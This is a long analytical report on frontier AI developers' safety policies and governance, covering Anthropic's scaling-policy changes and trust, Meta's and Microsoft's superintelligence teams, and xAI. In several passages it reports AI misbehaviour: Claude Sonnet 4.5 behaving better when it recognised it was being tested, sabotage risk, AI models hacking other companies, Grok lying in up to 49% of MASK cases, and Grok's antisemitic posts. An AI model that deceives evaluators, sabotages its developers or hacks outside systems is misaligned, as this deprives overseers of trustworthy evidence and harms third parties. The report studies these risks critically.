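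Anthropic's finances complicate its case. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had raised $141 billion by the autumn of 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it held, and it can pay that only if it keeps selling better models. Matuschak had warned that the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to speed up, and that a promise to resist those incentives needed a much fuller justification than Anthropic had given.

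Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

### What rivals copied

Amodei hopes to raise standards through what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would adopt a responsible practice, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity would push other companies to match it. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His evidence comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest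 in the practice.

Safety frameworks are the best public example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI described one a month later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI must have started work before it saw Anthropic's version, so the dates do not prove that it copied. The frameworks' influence on lawmakers is clearer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the European Union's AI Act.

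Competitors seem to have influenced Anthropic too. By April 2025, both Google and OpenAI had reserved the option to take fewer safety precautions if rivals did. Anthropic kept its unconditional promise for almost another year, then dropped it, also because of what rivals might do. OpenAI had paused frontier training work twice in 2026 before Anthropic announced a delay. Neither competitor has copied the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, although the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a similar role.

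Mowshowitz objects that by staying at the frontier to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others both to improve their safety practices and to hurry towards superintelligence. That is a poor trade if, as he thinks, even the best practices are still far from adequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep much of its influence.

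Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about what kind of problem AI safety is. Amodei believes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz thinks this treats safety as a matter of good management and moderate caution. That may be enough for present systems, whose faults developers can mostly find and correct. But if controlling a superintelligence requires scientific discoveries that nobody has made, even the most careful company could fail.

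### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe | A chess program, for example |
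| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but adds little to what a search engine or textbook offers | Claude models before May 2025 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act by itself to a limited degree | Claude Opus 4 and the Opus models that followed it |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later versions to define | |

Each level required stronger protections against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic's central commitment was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

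Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological, chemical or similar weapon, though it had not established that the model needed them. The protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

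By then, Anthropic had already begun to loosen the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for each change.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; fewer fixed rules on how to test; an early threshold for autonomy now leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Rushed tests were worse, fixed methods went out of date, and the autonomy in question was less dangerous than it had assumed |
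| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded one |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever other developers do | A careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace |
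| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Some of the early changes were reasonable. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. It also kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, as Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stressed. In the same month the company reviewed its first year under the policy and published its failures, which it still lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy.

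The 2025 changes are harder to defend. Companies define tests in advance so that they cannot choose their standard after seeing the model. Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. Its argument about insiders may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

### The end of the unconditional pause

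In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the next threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and that its judgement rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

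Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to improve its security, monitoring and testing. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It still uses the ASL labels for its present safeguards, but no longer lists in advance the controls future models will need.

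Anthropic now relies heavily on two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets itself public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, it must state how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. If it considers the risk high in absolute terms, it must say so, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Risk Reports are more informative than the old system of levels, under which a company could meet every requirement of ASL-3 without telling anyone how much risk remained.

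The critics' main answer concerns trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. People took jobs at Anthropic, or supported it in public, partly because it had said it would stop. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had harmed the company. The argument about careless rivals is serious, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the commitment anyway.

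The current policy, version 3.4, still contains commitments to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
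| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

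The last row follows from what the appendix omits, and it most closely matches Anthropic's description of the world. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when competition is close and safeguards elsewhere are weak, the same conditions it cites as its reason for changing the policy.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and look likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if computing and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition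 does not hold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need.

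### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in the autumn of 2026, although nothing in the appendix plainly required it to. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

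Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company might extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The delay counts against Mowshowitz's prediction a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Under the original 2023 policy, an outsider could, at least in principle, point to a test result and say that Anthropic had to stop. In November, Anthropic's leaders stopped because they thought they should, set their own standard for resuming, and could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

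### Safety research and its share of the work

Anthropic's research agenda follows from Amodei's belief that developers can shape a model and then check the result. To shape Claude, the company trains it on a published constitution that describes the values and behaviour it should have. To check it, researchers test its behaviour and study its internal workings. Co-founder Christopher Olah specialises in the second approach, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 his colleagues found millions of internal patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to recognisable ideas. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

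In 2025 Anthropic used such methods in a safety test before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that researchers were testing it, and it might have behaved well for that reason. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This is useful evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what ordinary tests miss, though it does not let researchers read a model's goals directly.

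AI systems also do part of the safety work. In July 2025 Anthropic described agents that question another model and examine its internals to find faults that researchers had planted. A later system searches for jailbreaks, ways to get around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 the company set a goal of using automated testing to find as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April.

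Judging whether a model has good intentions is much harder to delegate to AI systems than finding jailbreaks, because it is easy to check whether a jailbreak works. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a deceptive system could then manipulate the evidence. It wants very high standards of proof in that case but has not worked out the details.

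It is unclear how much of Anthropic's effort goes to safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks of AI, but this phrase is vague. Nolan reports that, as of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves take people away from building models, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than Amodei's phrase. But the share of staff working on safety can't be calculated without the size of the teams, and security staff protect Anthropic's commercial secrets as well as the public.

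### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's commercial arm. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) examines whether anyone can enforce the public missions of such companies. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not users or the general public, can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a listed company, those shareholders must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not start as a charity, so it has no equivalent of the promises that two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI.

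Its founders relied on the way they divided the votes instead. Anthropic describes five classes of share in its October filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as well | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
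| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office that month: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

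Under this structure, public investors would lose even if they all voted to replace the leadership and sell models faster, unless the founders were split. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, which could give the public a say. Investors can also apply pressure without votes, because a company with $800 billion of computing to pay for may need to raise money again. They did not object to the November delay, and the shares rose by about 7% after the announcement.

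It is much more doubtful whether the trust could hold the founders to the mission. Its strongest power is indirect, since a board majority it elected could dismiss Amodei as chief executive or refuse to approve a risky release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they depend on choosing directors and giving advice.

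The trust had not fully used even that power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. The fourth had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. He might therefore have had the deciding vote in a dispute about his own plans, on a board that the trust supposedly controlled. The agreement that governs the trust was also not public then.

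According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this, since none of the four made a career in AI safety. They may be able to spot financial or political trouble, but they would need others to tell them whether a model is safe to train. Anthropic helped with this in April 2026 by giving the trust the power to order outside reviews of Risk Reports.

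Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls a board's attempt to overrule a founder. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority but lost because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal role in overriding the trust.

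The balance would change if the founders left. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. The trust would then still choose most of the directors, and public shareholders would elect the rest. But Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years, so the founders will probably still be in charge when the company makes the decisions that matter most to its mission.

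## Meta and Microsoft and their superintelligence teams

Meta and Microsoft were among the world's most profitable companies when they set up teams to build superintelligence in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, plans to spread very capable AI as widely as possible, and promises "personal" superintelligence that each user would direct. Microsoft promises "humanist" superintelligence that people could control because its developers would limit its capabilities and what it does by itself.

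### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

For about a decade Meta's best-known AI group was FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), which the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun set up in 2013. Much like academics, its researchers studied long-term problems, published their results and gave away tools such as PyTorch, which many other laboratories use to build models. After the first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, a group closer to the company's products took over its development.

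Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, but he reorganised the company around that goal only after Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. In June Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In a 30 June memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He placed Meta's AI groups under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces the new organisation to a phone call between Wang and Zuckerberg.

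Meta recruited heavily from its rivals. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect offers of about that size. The hiring continued into 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined from OpenAI in August, having returned there earlier that year after a period at Thinking Machines Lab.

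FAIR's role at Meta shrank as the new laboratory grew. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team that builds its largest models. LeCun, who doubts that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence, left soon afterwards to start AMI Labs. In June 2026 Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song to lead its AI research. According to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026), she wants to work on "economically valuable" AI agents. That goal is much closer to a product plan than FAIR's old agenda was.

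Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States on superintelligence. That description is probably too narrow, since Meta also uses its data centres to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram.

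The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Maverick was a year old and had not been a strong model even when new, so this was an easy comparison. The improvement still suggests that Meta changed its research as well as the laboratory's name.

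### What "personal" means

Zuckerberg introduced the phrase to the public in a letter on 30 July 2025. TipRanks quotes him as writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He wrote that the open question was what people would use superintelligence for. According to PPC Land, he presented this as a choice between helping individuals pursue their own aims and automating society's work from the centre.

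He developed the idea into a theory of safety in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want different and conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone.
2. Competing people and institutions keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy.
3. Everyone should therefore have a superintelligent agent, aligned with its user's goals and not with the values of the company that made it.

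Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. But Meta also plans to auction extra computing to users. If more computing makes a better lawyer, the richer side will still have an advantage.

The theory fits cybersecurity better than biology. Software companies can use the same AI as attackers to find weaknesses, then send a fix to every user within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, and a virus could spread in the meantime. Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He also says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but that could be too late for a biological attack.

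His account of alignment has a similar weakness. He argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people often adopt products they only half trust, and an agent that hid its real aims could win as much trust as an honest one.

Recursive self-improvement makes a balance of power hardest to maintain. Zuckerberg thinks any laboratory whose AI does not use substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind. To keep people in control, he wants developers and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to support this self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

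Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. If so, users may not be able to balance such a system even if they hold most of the computing power. If the system had 10% of the total and users had the other 90%, the improvement would make its share worth 1,000 units against the users' 90, about eleven times as much. The balance would return only if the system's discoveries reached everyone else quickly, and Zuckerberg does not explain how that would happen.

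Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including one of Meta's, had already hacked other companies at least three times. These hacks had raised doubts about control. The article quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Zuckerberg would presumably reply that many systems can check one another. That helps if only one system misbehaves, but much less if the systems share the same fault.

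### Open weights for some models

Meta used to spread AI by publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its best models. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", but in a July 2025 letter he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). Meta later released Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models. On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. On 15 October, it released a much larger open model, Muse Spark Open, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.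 The licence limits commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

Three days earlier, Meta had released Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it called "a major leap toward personal superintelligence" in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers can use the model through Meta's servers but cannot download it. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

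Meta's policy in late 2026 was therefore to open some capable models and keep its best one closed. This is a reasonable precaution, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. It also leaves Meta in control of the model that matters most to the balance of power Zuckerberg describes. He warns in his essay that the greatest danger comes from laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves. Meta isn't keeping Muse Wonder for itself, since customers can use it, but the company can still change the terms or switch the model off.

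### Meta's safety framework

Meta released its first Muse models under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which it currently defines as people losing the ability to test a model properly before release or monitor it afterwards. Staff assess each model without its safeguards and give it one of three ratings.

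| Rating | What the model could do | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | It may release the model |
| High | Could substantially contribute to one if released | It will release the model only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Could contribute to one even during development, or would make one possible in a way that no safeguard can prevent in the planned use | It will continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release the model only on the same terms as for High |

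Under its framework, Meta compares what an attacker could do using its model with what they could do without any general-purpose AI. It therefore can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing out that a rival's model already has it.

Meta has softened its response to a Critical rating, at least in wording. The response was "stop development" in its 2025 framework and is "develop with mitigations" in the new one. The stricter access controls for a Critical model also apply only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

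Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, assign the rating and decide on release. Wang's job is to make Meta's models competitive, yet he also judges whether they are safe enough. In August, Zuckerberg promised a further check by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who disagreed with him.

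In the first results under the framework, Meta found that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. According to Meta (2026), none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to release the model. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July and reached the High threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta (2026) reported that several layers of protection had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

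Muse Spark Open was a harder test, because some of those protections work only on a company's own servers. Meta cannot watch what people do with a downloaded model, and a skilled user can often remove safety training by training the model further. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that the model met the release thresholds in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta published detailed results in the model card that came with the weights, but said the full evaluation report would follow. Outsiders needed the full report before the release, because nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

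### What "humanist" rules out

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, soon after a new contract with OpenAI lifted the limits on Microsoft's own AGI work. Its leader is Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that people would need to continually contain and align a system that keeps improving itself, and says he has met no developer or safety researcher with a reassuring account of how to do that. He therefore rules out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He also rejects a race to AGI and the aim of beating all humans at all tasks. Microsoft would instead build systems for particular problems, with firm limits on what they can do on their own.

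A system could diagnose diseases far better than any doctor without being able to hack a bank or design its own successor. If most of the benefits of superintelligence come from such specialised systems, people could have those benefits without first solving the problem of control.

Medicine is Suleyman's main example. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years and points to MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors diagnosed about 20%. The gap is impressive, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The cases were also unusual and all had a definite diagnosis, so the test could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm about a healthy patient.

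MAI-DxO also shows how hard it is to keep superintelligence specialised. Its task was narrow, but the program works by coordinating general language models that play a panel of doctors, and it got its best score with OpenAI's o3. Limits on the medical product would protect its users but would not settle how to control the general model it relies on. Suleyman also plans an AI companion that helps people learn, work and cope with daily life, and it is hard to see how that could be a specialised system.

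So far, Suleyman's restrictions are intentions rather than rules. He says Microsoft will not build superintelligence "at any cost", but he does not specify a limit on the systems' autonomy or a result that would make the team stop. Microsoft has had a separate framework for dangerous capabilities since February 2025. Suleyman admits that less careful developers may move faster and thinks only coordination among companies and governments can solve this problem.

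### How much of the change is in the name

There is a fairly strong case that Microsoft mostly renamed existing work in the team's first months. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes how Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, and other senior researchers shifted their focus to the new goal. MAI-DxO predated the team by several months. In spring 2026 Microsoft AI released MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, and the image generator MAI-Image-2. Both are specialised systems of the kind Suleyman favours, but they are ordinary commercial products, not evidence of progress towards superintelligence.

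More importantly, Microsoft changed what it allowed its researchers to attempt. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, connect the new team to the end of the old contractual limits. In March 2026, Microsoft also took Suleyman off its consumer Copilot products so that he could concentrate on building models, which suggests that the change was more than a new slogan.

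Meta changed its research much more than Microsoft did, and spent more doing so, but the superintelligence name also helps it sell fairly familiar products. In September 2026 the company launched a personal agent called Muse, which it promotes as "secure by design" (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*). Muse is less distinctive than the superintelligence name, because Meta's competitors also sell agents.

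Critics think the language is mainly for investors. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on Jeremy Daly's blog, calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Advertising pays for Meta's computing and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, it would bring in about $237 billion a year, while Meta's $600 billion plan would cost about $200 billion a year. Shareholders need a very good reason to accept that spending. Witman reports that Meta's finance chief has warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

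The same language helps with recruitment. Suleyman ends his essay by inviting talented people to apply and mentioning the team's new computing cluster. Researchers who can choose between several rich employers may well prefer one that says it is building the most important technology in history.

Zuckerberg himself says somebody has to build AI for individuals, because most other laboratories build it for companies and governments. Some of his critics accept part of this. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with the goal but considers him the last person to trust with it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that open models matter for security, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. Their objection is stronger than the complaint about investors, because a company can sincerely believe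 what it needs to tell its shareholders. But if billions of people rely on agents that Meta designs and mostly runs, Meta will hold much of the power that Zuckerberg says nobody should have.

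## xAI and Safe Superintelligence, founded by two former OpenAI co-founders

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of OpenAI, each later started a competitor. Musk launched xAI in 2023. It released its chatbot, Grok, within months and has built some of the world's largest data centres. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He promised that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, and it had released nothing by late November 2026.

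### Musk's case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk says that xAI exists to understand the universe. At its launch in July 2023, he also presented this goal as a safety strategy. He argued that an AI that wanted above all to understand the world would want humanity to survive, because it would find the world more interesting with people in it. He has also warned against training AI to say things it has reason to think are false. His usual example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after being ordered to hide the purpose of their mission.

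The warning about falsehood is the stronger part. People can catch a dangerous aim early if a model honestly reports what it believes and plans, and training it to mislead users on some subjects could plausibly make it more deceptive in general. But a model can know the truth without telling it. In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. On this test, larger models knew more facts but were no more honest.

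A system's knowledge also does not determine its goals. Two systems could have identical knowledge of a city's water supply, but one could aim to protect it and the other to poison it. Philosophers call the idea that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal the orthogonality thesis.

Curiosity is at least a goal, but being curious about something doesn't mean treating it kindly. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, yet breed and kill them in enormous numbers. A superintelligence that found people interesting might keep only a few of them, experiment on them, or decide it could learn more by using the Earth's resources for something else.

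Even if curiosity were the right goal, xAI would need a reliable way to instil it. Truth is particularly hard to train for, because a developer can only reward answers that it judges to be true, and a model may learn to give answers that the developer will accept even when they are false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, doubts that any developer is ready for it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

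In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contentious subjects, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. A few weeks earlier, Musk had said he would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct its errors and retrain the model on the result. The retrained model would then reflect Musk's and Grok's judgments about what is true.

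### The risk management framework and the safety record

xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the document in August. The August version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons.
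- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK.

The second was xAI's numerical test for the risk of losing control of a model, so the company had made honesty a safety requirement, in line with Musk's theory. But the limit was so loose that Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, passed despite lying in up to 49% of cases. Grok 4 had lied in 43%. MASK is also a weak test of control, since a deceptive model could recognise it and answer honestly.

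xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card and took about six weeks to publish one, twice as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The timing was especially bad for xAI because on the day before the release Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed a change to its instructions and apologised. It did better with Grok 4.1, whose card came out with the model.

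The most damaging episode so far came around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about such images. The article contrasts the mission of "truth-seeking artificial intelligence", a phrase SpaceX repeats in its filing, with xAI's habit of launching features with few safeguards. A truthful model could still produce these pictures on request, because the harm does not depend on a false belief.

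### Colossus and the merger into SpaceX

In March 2023, the month he registered xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. xAI has since added computing capacity as fast as any of its competitors. In 2024, it got Colossus, its first large data centre, running in Memphis in 122 days with 100,000 Nvidia processors, and doubled that number about three months later.

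According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies. The investor Tomasz Tunguz analysed the filing and found that 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025, or $12.7 billion, went to AI. SpaceX also said it had the first single training cluster to draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

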